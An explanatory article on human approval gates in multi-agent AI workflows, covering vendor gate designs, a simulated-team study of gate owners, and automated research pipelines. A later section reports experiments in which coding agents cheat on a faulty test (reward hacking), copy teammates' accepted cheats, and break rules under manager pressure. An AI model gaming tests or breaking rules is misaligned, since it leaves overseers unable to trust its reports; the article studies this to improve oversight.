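# Human approval gates in multi-agent AI workflows: who is responsible, whose expertise is used, and where work waits

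## What an approval gate is

An approval gate is a point in a workflow where a chosen action cannot take effect until a designated party approves it. Workplaces had such gates long before AI. For example, a second programmer signs off on a software change, or a senior clinician signs off on a treatment. As companies hand whole tasks to AI agents, software makers have built similar gates into the products that run these agents, usually under the label "human in the loop".

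An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. It can query a database, edit a file or send an email. A multi-agent workflow divides a job among several agents, which pass their results to one another. People may step in at some points.

Suppose an online retailer wants to cut the prices of 400 kitchen appliances before a Friday promotion. One agent collects sales figures and competitors' prices, a second proposes a new price for each product, a third writes the prices into the shop's database, and a fourth publishes them on the website. Three employees could each approve part of this work. A data analyst knows which sales figures to trust, a pricing specialist knows the margins and supplier contracts, and a database owner knows which other systems read the price table and how to restore it after a bad write. Adobe already runs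 something similar. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Adobe's agents build and verify pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, and engineers review the finished changes.

A gate's designated approver, or owner, is the person whose approval it requires. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) studies gates of this kind in simulated teams, where a language model plays the approver. In the paper's main design, the team decides which actions need approval and from whom, and actions without an owner go ahead as normal.

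### The parts of a gate

The simplest trigger is the name of a tool. In OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a developer marks a tool such as "cancel order" as needing approval, and every call to that tool pauses the run. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, also lets the developer check the details of a call, so a 2% price cut could run while a 30% cut waits. In an example from Microsoft's *Multistage and AI approvals in agent flows (preview)*, an expense claim above $5,000 goes on to a manager, while a smaller claim is approved once an AI reviewer accepts it.

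Amazon Web Services (AWS) sorts actions by risk instead. Under its *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, reading data needs no approval, a low-risk write needs one reviewer, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need something stricter. AWS wants fixed rules rather than a language model to sort the actions, because text that an attacker has planted in a request could make a model rate the action as harmless. AWS also lets a reviewer approve a narrow pattern of actions in advance, and nobody then reviews the individual actions that match it.

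Toolkits for developers leave the choice of owner mostly open. LangChain's settings list the answers a reviewer may give for each tool but do not name a reviewer. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* explains that, in OpenAI's toolkit, a request from a nested agent appears on the outermost run, and the developer's application has to send it to the right screen. If the retailer's developers don't plan for this, a request to overwrite the price table may go to whoever started the run, perhaps the pricing specialist, who cannot judge it. Microsoft's product for business processes, by contrast, has an "Assigned to" field and a choice between "First to respond" and "Everyone must approve".

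Approval is only a check if the approver sees the right information. AWS lists showing the proposed action without the agent's reasoning, data sources and likely consequences as a common mistake. An agent's prompts, tool outputs and retrieved documents are far too long to fit in a notification, so AWS recommends storing the full record and highlighting the factors the decision depends on. *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, from the cloud company Cloudflare, adds that people should see exactly what the action will do, including every argument. The database owner should therefore see the 400 rows and their new values, rather than a line reading "update appliance prices".

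LangChain provides four answers:

- Approve runs the action as proposed.
- Edit changes it first, so the pricing specialist could reduce the cut on one oven from 30% to 10%. LangChain advises small edits, because a large one may lead the model to rethink its approach and run the tool more than once.
- Reject stops the action and returns feedback to the agent.
- Respond supplies the answer to a question. It is unsafe as a way of refusing, because the software treats the reply as a successful result.

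GitHub, a platform where programmers store and release code, has a simpler approval gate. According to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, the reviewer can either approve or reject a deployment, and a rejection makes the whole workflow fail.

If nobody answers an approval request, LangChain's software leaves the action pending. A Cloudflare gate can wait for months, or until a deadline that the developer sets; the sample code for an expense claim sends a reminder after four hours, escalates to a manager after 24 hours and stops waiting after seven days. An older enterprise version of GitHub failed any job that nobody had approved within 30 days. AWS recommends a safe fallback, which typically means blocking the action, and OpenAI gives the same advice for cybersecurity work. If a gate allowed the action when nobody answered, it would only delay it. But blocking can also cause problems. If the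 specialist is on holiday, the appliances will still have their old prices on Friday.

For the price change, one workable arrangement puts a gate wherever one employee knows something that the others do not.

| Action that waits | Owner | What the owner needs to see | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the sales figures to propose prices | Data analyst | Source and dates of the figures, known gaps | Request passes to a second analyst |
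| Adopting the 400 new prices | Pricing specialist | Old and new prices, margins, contract limits | Old prices stay |
| Writing to the price table | Database owner | Exact rows and values, state of the backup | Write stays blocked |

### Arrangements that resemble a gate

In review after the fact, the action runs first and a person examines the result. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a mode like this in Claude Code, the AI company's programming agent, where the agent edits files without asking and the user reads the changes later. This works for a draft on a programmer's own machine, but less well for a price that customers have already paid. The same review can be after the fact for one action and a gate for another. Adobe's engineers see a page only after the agents have written it, so they review the writing after the fact. If the page cannot go live until an engineer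 accepts it, their review is also a gate on publication.

An agent can also ask for help. Claude Code has a built-in tool for asking the user questions, and Cloudflare documents a mechanism called elicitation, which lets a tool's developer make a call pause for missing information. The reply supplies information and need not approve any action. Requests for help and approval gates are both forms of escalation, which means sending a decision from an automated process to a person. However, a request for help depends on the agent recognizing that it needs help. An agent that has mistaken pre-tax prices for after-tax prices has no reason to ask, but a gate on the database write would still hold the change for approval.

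Approving a whole plan puts one gate in front of many actions. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores and writes a plan, and normally cannot edit anything until the user approves it. The user then chooses whether to approve edits one by one as well. In figures Anthropic published in August 2026, users rejected 39% of plans and 3% of requests for individual actions. This does not prove that people examine plans more carefully, because most single commands are probably harmless and a user who rejects a plan may simply want something else built. In the retailer's case, the specialist who approves a plan agrees that appliances will get cheaper, but the 400 rows do not exist yet.

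An automated check uses rules or a second model instead of a person. OpenAI calls such checks guardrails and recommends human approval before side effects such as cancellations and edits. In a multi-agent workflow, OpenAI's input guardrails cover only the first agent in the chain, and its output guardrails cover only the agent that produces the final result. Guardrails at the two ends of the retailer's workflow would therefore miss the database write in the middle. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier model reviews actions before they run. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

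Such a model is a gate in the broad sense because the action waits for its decision, and Microsoft calls its own version an AI approval stage. But nobody can hold a model accountable for a wrong price. Microsoft recommends that sensitive cases, including financial transactions, still go through a human approval stage.

### Two hard cases

An approval gate can belong to a group in which any member may approve the action. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* describes a rule under which a project can list up to six people or teams as reviewers, and a single approval from any of them releases the job. This is an approval gate because the action waits until a designated party releases it, and the whole group is its owner. But it is a poor way to settle who should review the request. If ten employees can approve it, each may assume that a colleague is reading it, and the first to approve may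 have read the least. Microsoft's "First to respond" has the same weakness.

An approval gate requires an approver who can refuse. If a manager will publish the new prices whatever the analyst answers, the analyst is only acknowledging the decision, and there is no gate. Software can cause the same problem by accident. In LangChain, a test on the details of a call can determine whether it needs review, and that test runs again when the agent resumes. For example, a test might require review whenever a new price is far below a competitor's current one. If the specialist rejects the cut but the competitor has lowered its own price in the meantime, the test no longer requires review and the cut goes through. LangChain warns that the tool then runs and the software ignores the reviewer's answer, even a rejection.

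Gates that can be overridden are a less clear case. By default, GitHub lets administrators run waiting jobs without the reviewers' approval, though a project can turn this off. Everyone without administrator rights, which can include the agents, still needs approval. Listed reviewers can also approve deployments they started themselves, unless the project turns on a setting that prevents it.

### Duty to check and answerability

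A gate can assign two kinds of responsibility to different people. The duty to check is the job of examining an action before it is taken. Answerability is the obligation to explain the outcome afterward, and it may include taking the blame. A responsibility signal is anything in the workflow that shows participants who has the duty to check a given action, such as a name beside the pending request.

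A log makes it easy to hold someone answerable for an approval. AWS advises recording the reviewer's identity, the times of the request and the response, and the decision. Cloudflare's sample audit table requires an entry for whoever decided but leaves the reason optional. If one of the ten employees clicks "approve" on the price change, an inquiry the following week will find that employee's name in the log, even though nobody gave them the job of checking prices. However, the sample approval screen in Cloudflare's documentation sends the fixed label "admin" with every approval, so a developer who copied it unchanged would have a log that identifies no one.

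The retailer could also give someone the duty to check without making them answerable for the result. It might tell the database owner to examine every write, but keep no record of approvals and leave the head of retail to explain a bad price to customers. The law may also hold the company responsible rather than the employee who approved the write.

It can also be unclear what an approval covers. A database owner who confirms that the write changes the right 400 rows has not judged whether the prices make sense. If the log entry reads "price change approved", a reader can't tell which of these the owner checked.

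### What gates might recover

Instead of using gates, the retailer could put the three employees and the agents in a shared workspace to discuss the work. Research on groups suggests that they would not use everything they know. Ivan Steiner's *Group Process and Productivity* (1972) calls this shortfall process loss, the gap that poor coordination creates between what a team's members could achieve together and what the team does achieve. Kotalwar and colleagues report the same pattern in simulated teams, where extra collaborators could make the result worse.

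In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus found that one source of the loss is that groups discuss information all members share more readily than information only one member holds. All three employees know about Friday's promotion and the competitor's latest offer, so they will tend to discuss these. Only the analyst knows that sales fell in March because the warehouse ran out of stock. Only the pricing specialist knows that one supplier's contract sets a minimum price, and only the database owner knows that the table holds prices before tax. Any of these three facts could change the decision, but the group will hear it only if the person who knows it brings it up.

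Groups cope partly by remembering who knows what, which psychologists call transactive memory. *Transactive Memory* (Wegner, 1987) analyses it as a form of group mind. The analyst doesn't need to know the supplier contracts, only that the pricing specialist does. In a later paper on close couples, Wegner and two co-authors expected that imposing a way of dividing up what to remember might interfere with the one the partners already had. A team that has worked together for years might have the same trouble if someone else picks its gate owners.

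A new team of people and agents has no such history, so Kotalwar and colleagues have their simulated teams write a shared group memory before the work starts. This record is open to the whole team and lists who knows what, who does what and what evidence the result needs. The team uses it to choose the gates and their owners. The record then stays fixed, so it doesn't include knowledge that emerges during the work.

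Gates of this kind are meant to make responsibility clearer and to make better use of expertise. Responsibility is clearer because a named owner cannot easily assume that the check belongs to someone else. Better use of expertise, or expertise routing, means getting a decision to the person with the relevant knowledge in time to change the outcome. For example, the specialist has to look at the oven priced below the contract minimum before the price takes effect, even if the conversation never turned to contracts. A gate can achieve one aim without the other. If the pricing specialist owns the database write, everyone knows who is responsible for the check, but it is worth little because the specialist's expertise is in pricing.

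Both hopes depend on the approver actually checking each request. Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many approval requests, and AWS warns that sending every action to people leads them to approve without checking. Anthropic's users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for single actions, which suggests fatigue, though a careful reader would approve most of them too. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's proposal even when it is wrong, can occur without fatigue. The specialist may accept the first table of 400 prices because it arrives complete and with a confident explanation. The catch rate can distinguish these habits from sound judgement, which approval rates cannot do. It is the share of harmful or unauthorised actions reaching an approver that the approver blocks, and it was 13.6% among 1,053 paid testers in Anthropic's own study.

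## Simulated teams in which an approver is named

Kotalwar and colleagues ran 1,482 sessions to test whether a team works better when it names approvers for its own actions. Every participant was a language model, including the ones playing people. This let them keep the tasks, the model and the team members the same and change only the rules for working together, which would be very expensive with employees. But it also means no person approved anything in the study.

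*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) describes the software these teams worked in. The software gives people and agents a shared workspace where they can send messages, run analysis code and edit a common document without taking turns. A language model can stand in for the person.

### The teams and their task

The 38 tasks are the archaeology part of DiscoveryBench, a benchmark of data-analysis problems. In each task, the team gets a few data files and a question, such as in which century copper first peaked. The team has to find the right columns, decide what counts as a peak, do the calculations, and write a hypothesis with its evidence into an editor. A language model then scores the hypothesis from 0 to 1 against the benchmark's reference answer.

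A session has one AI agent and up to two simulated humans, a data specialist and a researcher. The specialist is instructed to match the question to columns, apply time windows and check the numbers. The researcher checks the wording of the question (first or second, peak or highest value) and whether the evidence supports the answer. The agent and the simulated humans all run on the same model, DeepSeek V3.2, and the specialist's and researcher's profiles are private text added to a shared prompt. The specialist therefore has different things to look out for, but no skill that the agent lacks. The agent sees everything the team has done, while each simulated human sees only the chat and its own past actions.

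Kotalwar and colleagues compared four arrangements: an unstructured workspace, a shared group memory without gates, gates with preassigned owners, and a shared memory with gates whose owners the team chose. They tried each arrangement with the data specialist, with the researcher and with both. The agent working alone was the 13th variant. They ran each variant three times on each of 38 tasks, for a total of 1,482 sessions.

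### How a team chooses its gates and owners

In the full arrangement, the team settles who approves what before it analyzes anything.

1. The participants look at the question and the data files and discuss what each of them can contribute.
2. They draft the shared memory of expertise, duties and evidence criteria, and revise the entries until everyone agrees.
3. They use this record to choose the gated actions and name an owner for each.
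4. The memory freezes and the analysis begins.
5. When someone proposes a gated action, the owner can judge it against the criteria the team agreed on.

Gating only some actions follows an automated research pipeline in which a few targeted interventions had worked better than constant oversight. Letting the team choose those actions and their owners is new. In the variant with preassigned owners, the experimenters chose them by type of action, so one participant might own every edit to the answer, whatever the question. Teams in that variant wrote no shared memory.

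### Performance

The lone agent scored 0.71, with a standard error of 0.05. The table gives the teams' average scores, with standard errors across tasks in brackets.

| Arrangement | Agent and data specialist | Agent and researcher | Agent and both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | 0.69 (0.06) | 0.68 (0.07) | 0.63 (0.06) |
| Shared memory only | 0.73 (0.05) | 0.64 (0.05) | 0.69 (0.06) |
| Preassigned gates only | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.71 (0.05) | 0.64 (0.06) |
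| Memory and team-chosen gates | 0.72 (0.05) | 0.73 (0.06) | 0.76 (0.05) |

Unstructured teams did worse than the agent on its own. The team with both simulated humans did worst, even though it sent 6.1 messages per session, compared with 3.5 in the two-person teams. Kotalwar and colleagues interpret this as process loss. Shao and colleagues had found a similar drop on data-analysis tasks with GPT-4o. Their agent scored 0.408 alone and 0.311 with a simulated person, which rose to 0.434 when the agent had to decide before each move whether to act, send a message or wait. Llama-3.1-70B, however, did better with the simulated person than without.

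The shared memory and the gates together raised the three-person score from 0.63 to 0.76. If the two averages were independent, this gain of 0.13 would have a standard error of about 0.08, putting it about 1.7 standard errors above zero, a little short of the usual threshold of two. Both kinds of team attempted the same 38 tasks, so a task-by-task comparison might be more precise, but Kotalwar and colleagues do not report one. In the two-person teams, the gains were only 0.03 and 0.05.

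The full arrangement beat the lone agent by 0.05, less than one standard error. The structure mostly recovered what the team had lost by having more members.

### Who took the initiative

The biggest change was in how evenly the participants led the work. Kotalwar and colleagues measured this with initiative entropy, which they took from Collaborative Gym. A language model reads each message and decides whether it takes the initiative, either by directing what others should do or by giving concrete information or asking a concrete question. If p₁ is the first participant's share of all such messages, p₂ the second's and so on, the score for a team of N is:

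H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_N log p_N) / log N

The score is 1 when everyone takes the initiative equally often and 0 when one participant always takes it. Suppose a three-member team sends 12 messages that take the initiative. If the agent sends ten and each simulated human sends one, the score is 0.52. If the agent sends seven and the humans send three and two, the score is 0.87. The actual averages were close to these, at 0.54 for the unstructured three-member team and 0.85 with memory and gates. A team can therefore score 0.85 even if the agent takes the initiative more often than the two humans combined.

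Shao and colleagues set the score to zero whenever any member takes no initiative. The formula printed by Kotalwar and colleagues has no such rule. If two participants each take initiative in six messages and the third in none, the session scores 0 by Shao and colleagues' method and 0.63 by Kotalwar and colleagues' formula, so scores from the two papers aren't comparable.

The labels are also rough. Shao and colleagues compared their classifier's labels for 60 messages with those of two human annotators and got an average kappa of 0.425, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kotalwar and colleagues used a different model for labeling.

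### One question, two sessions

Kotalwar and colleagues compare pairs of sessions to show how gates might help. One question is in which century house sizes and daggers significantly decreased at the same time for the second time. To answer it, a team has to find the right two columns, define a significant decrease, and identify the second century in which both columns show one.

In the unstructured session, both simulated humans contributed, but the team adopted a criterion based on a rolling window, which looks at several centuries at once, and nobody kept it out of the final hypothesis. In the session with memory and gates, the data specialist matched the question's terms to columns and later validated the evidence. The researcher checked the setup and whether the answer fitted the question. The agent computed the candidate events and only then edited the answer.

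The copper question shows the difference between advice and approval. In the unstructured session, the data specialist asked for broader evidence and for a check that the answer fitted the question. The agent went ahead anyway, smoothed the data and reported a peak in the ninth century BCE. The reference answer was the 35th century BCE. In the other session, the specialist checked the criterion before the edit, and the agent revised its computation.

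The researchers picked these examples to illustrate the mechanism, so they show that a gate can work this way but not how often it does. Kotalwar and colleagues do not report how many actions the teams gated or how often an owner refused one, so nobody can calculate a catch rate. The owners may have approved most actions, and agreeing on criteria beforehand may have accounted for much of the benefit.

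### What the gates did on their own

Three-person teams with only preassigned gates scored 0.64, almost the same as teams with no structure. Teams with only the memory scored 0.69, and teams with both scored 0.76. Kotalwar and colleagues suggest that the two parts complement each other, because the memory gives the team a basis for choosing owners and the gates make the choice binding.

The two-person teams fit this pattern less well. With the data specialist, each part alone scored slightly higher than both together. With the researcher, preassigned gates came close to the full arrangement, and memory alone did worse than no structure. This may be because a team of two has little choice of owner, so discussing the choice adds less. The standard errors are 0.05 to 0.07, so chance could also explain most of these differences.

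Among teams that already had the memory, adding team-chosen gates raised the three-person team's score from 0.69 to 0.76 and the researcher team's from 0.64 to 0.73. The data specialist's team stayed about the same, going from 0.73 to 0.72. This is probably the best evidence in the study that the gates themselves helped, since these teams had the memory both with and without gates.

The study doesn't show that owners chosen by the team are better than preassigned ones. Teams that chose their owners scored 0.76 and teams with preassigned owners scored 0.64, but the latter also lacked the shared memory. The study did not include a team with both a shared memory and preassigned owners, which would be needed to settle the matter. It also had no team with deliberately mismatched owners, such as a data specialist who approves the wording and a researcher who approves the code. Still, a company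 that lists an owner for each type of action in a settings file would be copying the arrangement that scored 0.64.

The process measures point in different directions for the memory and the gates. These are the averages for three-person teams, with the lone agent for comparison.

| Measure | Lone agent | Unstructured | Memory only | Preassigned gates only | Memory and team-chosen gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
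| Messages per session | n/a | 6.1 | 15 | 6.5 | 18 |
| Initiative entropy | n/a | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Profile alignment | n/a | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Hypothesis support | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Preassigned gates hardly changed how the team shared initiative. In two-person teams, they lowered the score slightly, from 0.31 to 0.25 with the data specialist and from 0.37 to 0.29 with the researcher. Nearly all of the rise in the score came with the shared memory. This makes sense because writing the memory requires everyone to make proposals and ask questions, whereas an owner who replies "okay" to a request takes no initiative by the classifier's definition.

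Hypotheses were better supported by evidence when gates were preassigned. A language model scored support by judging whether the evidence in the session record backed the submitted hypothesis. Support rose from 0.18 to 0.24 with the data specialist and from 0.18 to 0.25 with the researcher. In the three-person team it rose only from 0.19 to 0.22, and memory without any gates reached 0.23. The standard errors are 0.04 to 0.06, so even the larger gains are tentative.

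No team matched the lone agent's 0.28. This result fits poorly with the idea that gates work by making someone check the evidence. The three-person team with memory and gates scored highest for correct answers, but its sessions contained less support for those answers than the lone agent's did. Support may be harder to establish when several participants share the work, because the judge has to piece it together from their separate actions. The extra checks may also have concerned the wording of the answer more than the evidence.

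### Responsibility and expertise

Kotalwar and colleagues conclude that the structured teams had "clearer responsibility signals" and better routing of expertise. The signals are clearer by design, because every gated action has a named owner, but the study did not directly measure whether participants acted on them. The researchers could have stopped a session halfway and asked each participant who had to check the next edit, or counted the errors that got past an owner who should have caught them.

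Initiative entropy is a poor substitute for such a measure. It would be close to 1 for a team in which everyone makes suggestions and nobody has the duty to check, and it could be close to 0 for a team in which one careful owner rejects every bad edit. The study also does not address answerability, because a simulated approver has no job or reputation to lose and will never have to explain the result to a manager.

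The evidence on expertise is a little more direct. Profile alignment measures whether a simulated human's contributions fit both its profile and what the task needed. It rose from 0.66 in the unstructured three-person team to 0.70 with memory and gates, or by about one standard error. In the two-person teams it changed by 0.01. The simulated humans were already making roughly the right kind of contribution in the unstructured teams, which suggests that the problem was getting the rest of the team to use it.

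Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, found the same problem in teams made up only of AI agents. They had four models discuss a question for four rounds and then vote. On five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% below their best member, and telling the team who the expert was did not close the gap. The models tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams did worse. In earlier research the researchers cite, by contrast, human teams reliably matched their expert once they knew who it was.

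This is an argument for gates in teams of models, because a gate lets the expert stop an action, while a record of who knows what only identifies the expert. However, if employees are more likely than language models to listen to an expert without a gate, the gain in the simulated teams may overstate what gates would add to a team of employees. A gate with a single owner also carries a risk, because nobody can outvote an owner who is wrong. Pappu and colleagues found that the teams' habit of compromise protected them against a member instructed to sabotage the work.

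Structure also takes time. With memory and gates, the three-person teams sent three times as many messages as without them, and more than two messages for each action of any other kind. Models can exchange 18 messages quickly, but three employees who had to do the same for a single question about copper would probably ask whether the benefit was worth the time.

### How closely simulated users match people

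Kotalwar and colleagues rely on Collaborative Gym for the claim that its simulated users behave like real ones. Shao and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o playing the user. Paid annotators read 100 simulated sessions from each of three tasks: planning a trip, writing the related-work section of a paper and analyzing data. By majority vote, they judged that the simulated user responded appropriately in 93% of sessions, was consistent in 92% and was plausible as a person in 90.3%.

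The annotators also compared sessions in pairs and tried to tell which user was simulated. In 26% of their answers about pairs with one real and one simulated user, they said they could not tell. When they chose, they were right 56.9% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing (p = 0.09). But there were only 50 such pairs with three answers each, which leaves about 111 choices, and a test this small could easily miss a modest ability to tell people from models.

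Shao and colleagues then ran 150 sessions with 99 real people. The agents made broadly the same kinds of mistakes with real and simulated partners (the rank correlation between the two sets of error frequencies was 0.803). In data analysis, people preferred the joint result to one from an agent working alone 74% of the time. But every session with a real person produced a finished result, because people pushed to get the task done, while with simulated users the same kind of agent finished 89% of the data analyses and 74% of the travel plans.

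A later and larger comparison is less reassuring. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 451 people and 31 simulators the same 165 customer-service tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, which volunteered more information and were more cooperative. The best simulator on a 0-to-100 index of similarity to human users was DeepSeek-V3.1, an earlier version of the model in the gate experiments. It scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

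On the index, DeepSeek-V3.1's communication style was far from human, at 45.1 against a human score of 87.4, but its reactions when something went wrong were fairly close, at 87.6 against 93.5. The reaction score matters more for an approver, but it comes from counting things like accusatory words and changes of approach, so it doesn't measure whether the model would refuse the same actions as a person. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate on similar tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user.

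It is hard to say which way simulating the approver biases the results on gates. A simulated approver that is too agreeable would let bad actions through, making the gate look less useful than it is. But a simulated approver also reads every request immediately and doesn't get tired, which could make the gate look more useful than it is; the human testers in Anthropic's study blocked only 13.6% of harmful actions. The second problem seems more serious because a gate depends on the approver's attention.

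### What an approval tells other agents

An approval can influence agents other than the one that asked for it. If a shared workspace's record shows that an action went through, the next agent may infer that similar actions are acceptable. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents.

The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. They were told not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs. If they could not finish the task properly, they were to write "ABORT" and explain why. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input. In the team versions, agents could also open a file with their teammates' earlier code, and most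 versions of the file marked each submission as accepted or rejected.

Among agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7% cheated when working alone, 4% when they saw only honest work, and 94% when they saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Vaid found the same effect in the other OpenAI models. A single accepted cheat raised the rate from 9% to 86% in gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra.

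In the first 11 experiments, the software automatically accepted any code that passed the visible tests, including the faulty code. One later version of the record read "accepted by the project lead", but no person had actually accepted the code. The experiments are therefore evidence about how agents respond to a record of approval, whoever or whatever produced it. They can't show how often a human approver would have let the cheat through.

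Vaid tested whether the label itself mattered by showing agents the same cheat with different labels. The odds of copying it were 22 times higher when it was labelled as accepted than when it was labelled as rejected, labelled as accepted but later reversed, or left unlabelled. Adding one line to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

Agents also responded to the rule for acceptance before anyone had cheated. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents without teammates cheated. Of the 68 team agents who saw an empty record and were not told this rule, 4 cheated. A company that tells its agents what its approvers look for might have the same problem. If the retailer's agents learn that the pricing specialist approves any price above cost, they may ignore the minimum price in the supplier's contract.

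Permission from a manager can have a similar effect. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve models as purchasing assistants that had to follow an environmental regulation when choosing a supplier. Pressure from a manager and news of how other agents had fared after breaking the rule each led to large compliance failures across the models, which included DeepSeek V3.2.

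Most agents copied a cheat even when the automatic system had marked it as rejected. In another experiment, Vaid replaced the automatic labels with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated.

It is unclear how much of that 34% comes from seeing the rejected cheat, because Vaid describes no comparison group in this experiment that saw an empty record. In an earlier experiment, where the instructions stated the rule for acceptance, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. The result from the automatic labels is more convincing, since so few agents cheated after seeing only honest work.

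Agents probably copy cheats for two reasons, and rejecting a cheat removes only the first. An accepted cheat shows the agent that cheating is allowed, and any cheat in the record, accepted or not, shows it a method that works. Honest code had failed the faulty test every time, so the cheat was the only example of how to pass. This suggests that a gate should keep rejected proposals out of the record that other agents read, though Vaid has not tested whether that would stop the copying. The owner's log could still include them.

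The effect can carry over to the next task, at least within one conversation. Vaid gave agents a second problem and a blank record. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those that had started with a blank record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Starting a new session after a mistaken approval may therefore help more than correcting the old one.

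Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The ranking of models may depend on the setup, since *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Vaid's tasks were all programming problems with a single faulty test, and most of the experiments began with a planted cheat. An agent that sets prices may be less likely to copy a bad example when it has honest ones that also work.

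Objections from a teammate helped most when they came early. In one experiment, an honest agent posted a message that named the faulty test and repeated the rule. After reading it, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labeled the cheat, compared with 82% if the record had already marked it as accepted. With one unlabeled cheat in view, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. These results are a reason for an approval gate to show the owner any objections from other participants before the decision, and to hold the action until those participants have had time to object.

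## Automated research: at which points a person's input helps

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the automated research pipeline that led Kotalwar and colleagues to require human approval for only some actions. Liu, Qiu and colleagues ran the pipeline under seven schedules of human input, from none to approval at every stage.

AutoResearchClaw turns a research idea into a paper in 23 stages. The first nine cover the literature, the hypotheses and the design of the experiment. The next six write the code, run it and analyze the results, and the last eight draft, revise and check the paper. When the system forms hypotheses and when it analyzes results, three agents with different roles criticize the work and a synthesizer combines their views. If an experiment fails, the system repairs it or goes back to form new hypotheses. The system also records every number the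 experiments produce and rejects a draft whose results section contains any other number.

### Seven schedules of input

Liu and colleagues tried each schedule on the same ten machine-learning topics. They scored the finished papers from 1 to 10 and counted a score of 5 or more as acceptance. The published acceptance rates leave out the runs that produced no valid paper, but the last column counts those runs as failures.

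| Mode | Where input arrives | Interventions | Valid papers | Mean quality | Accepted, share of valid | Accepted, out of ten topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Nowhere | 0 | 8 | 4.03 | 25.0% | 2 |
| Gate-Only | Literature screening, experiment design, final quality check | 3 | 10 | 5.03 | 50.0% | 5 |
| Pre-Experiment | Literature screening, hypotheses, experiment design | 3 | 8 | 4.28 | 37.5% | 3 |
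| Post-Experiment | Result analysis, paper draft, final quality check | 3 | 6 | 5.08 | 50.0% | 3 |
| CoPilot | The six points of the two modes above | 6 | 8 | 7.27 | 87.5% | 7 |
| Thorough | Boundaries between phases | 8 | 7 | 4.86 | 42.9% | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | Every stage | 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 50.0% | 5 |

CoPilot, the targeted mode, still ranks first when topics that produced no paper are included, but its acceptance rate falls from 87.5% to 70%. Its lead in quality also shrinks. If each missing paper gets the lowest possible score of 1, CoPilot averages 6.0 and Step-by-Step averages 5.2.

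Gate-Only matched Step-by-Step on acceptance with three interventions instead of 23. It also did better than the two other modes that used three interventions, perhaps because its gates fall both before and after the experiment.

### What early and late input repaired

Early input made experiments feasible. On one topic, it reduced a design from 240 combinations of conditions to 60 and specified the statistical tests. Late input kept the paper's claims in line with what the experiments had measured. Post-Experiment input produced some of the best individual papers, but it could not help when there were no results to write about. Of the 13 runs that ended without a valid paper, 11 stopped at the drafting stage because the earlier stages had produced no usable measurements. Some lacked a software library or a dataset, and others had plans too large for the time allowed.

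The counts only partly support this account. Pre-Experiment produced eight valid papers, the same as Full-Auto, so there is no clear sign that early input saved runs that would otherwise have failed. Post-Experiment is identical to Full-Auto until the results are in, yet it produced two fewer valid papers. Chance probably explains much of that difference, so other two-paper differences in the table may also mean little.

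The clearest example is a topic that required the system to compare versions of cross-validation on small samples. Cross-validation estimates how well a model will perform on new data by repeatedly holding some data back. In the Full-Auto run, all eight versions reported exactly zero bias and zero variance, so the results could not show which was best. An automatic check flagged the identical results, but the run continued. The register did not flag them, because the zeros were real outputs of the code. The paper scored 4.0.

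In the CoPilot run, a person told the system to check that the versions gave different results, make sure the slowest version fitted the time budget, and claim only what the logs supported. The experiment then found differences among nine versions, and the paper scored 8.0. However, the debating agents in this run had raised similar objections, so the person's guidance may not be the only reason for these results.

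A simpler gate might also have worked. The software had already detected the identical results in the Full-Auto run, so a rule that paused the run after such a warning would have shown a person the problem before the paper was written.

### Does targeted input beat constant approval?

Liu and colleagues conclude that targeted input "consistently outperforms" both full autonomy and step-by-step oversight. But the human input in their experiment came from a script. They describe it in the appendix as "scripted expert interventions" and confirm in the ethics statement that no live participants took part. The experiment therefore can't show whether 23 requests wear a person down.

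The modes also differed in the kind of input people gave. In CoPilot, a researcher can help form hypotheses, choose baselines and write parts of the paper. The appendix describes this mode as full intervention with automatic approval, which suggests that researchers helped mainly through ideas and corrections. It describes the interventions in Step-by-Step as mostly approvals.

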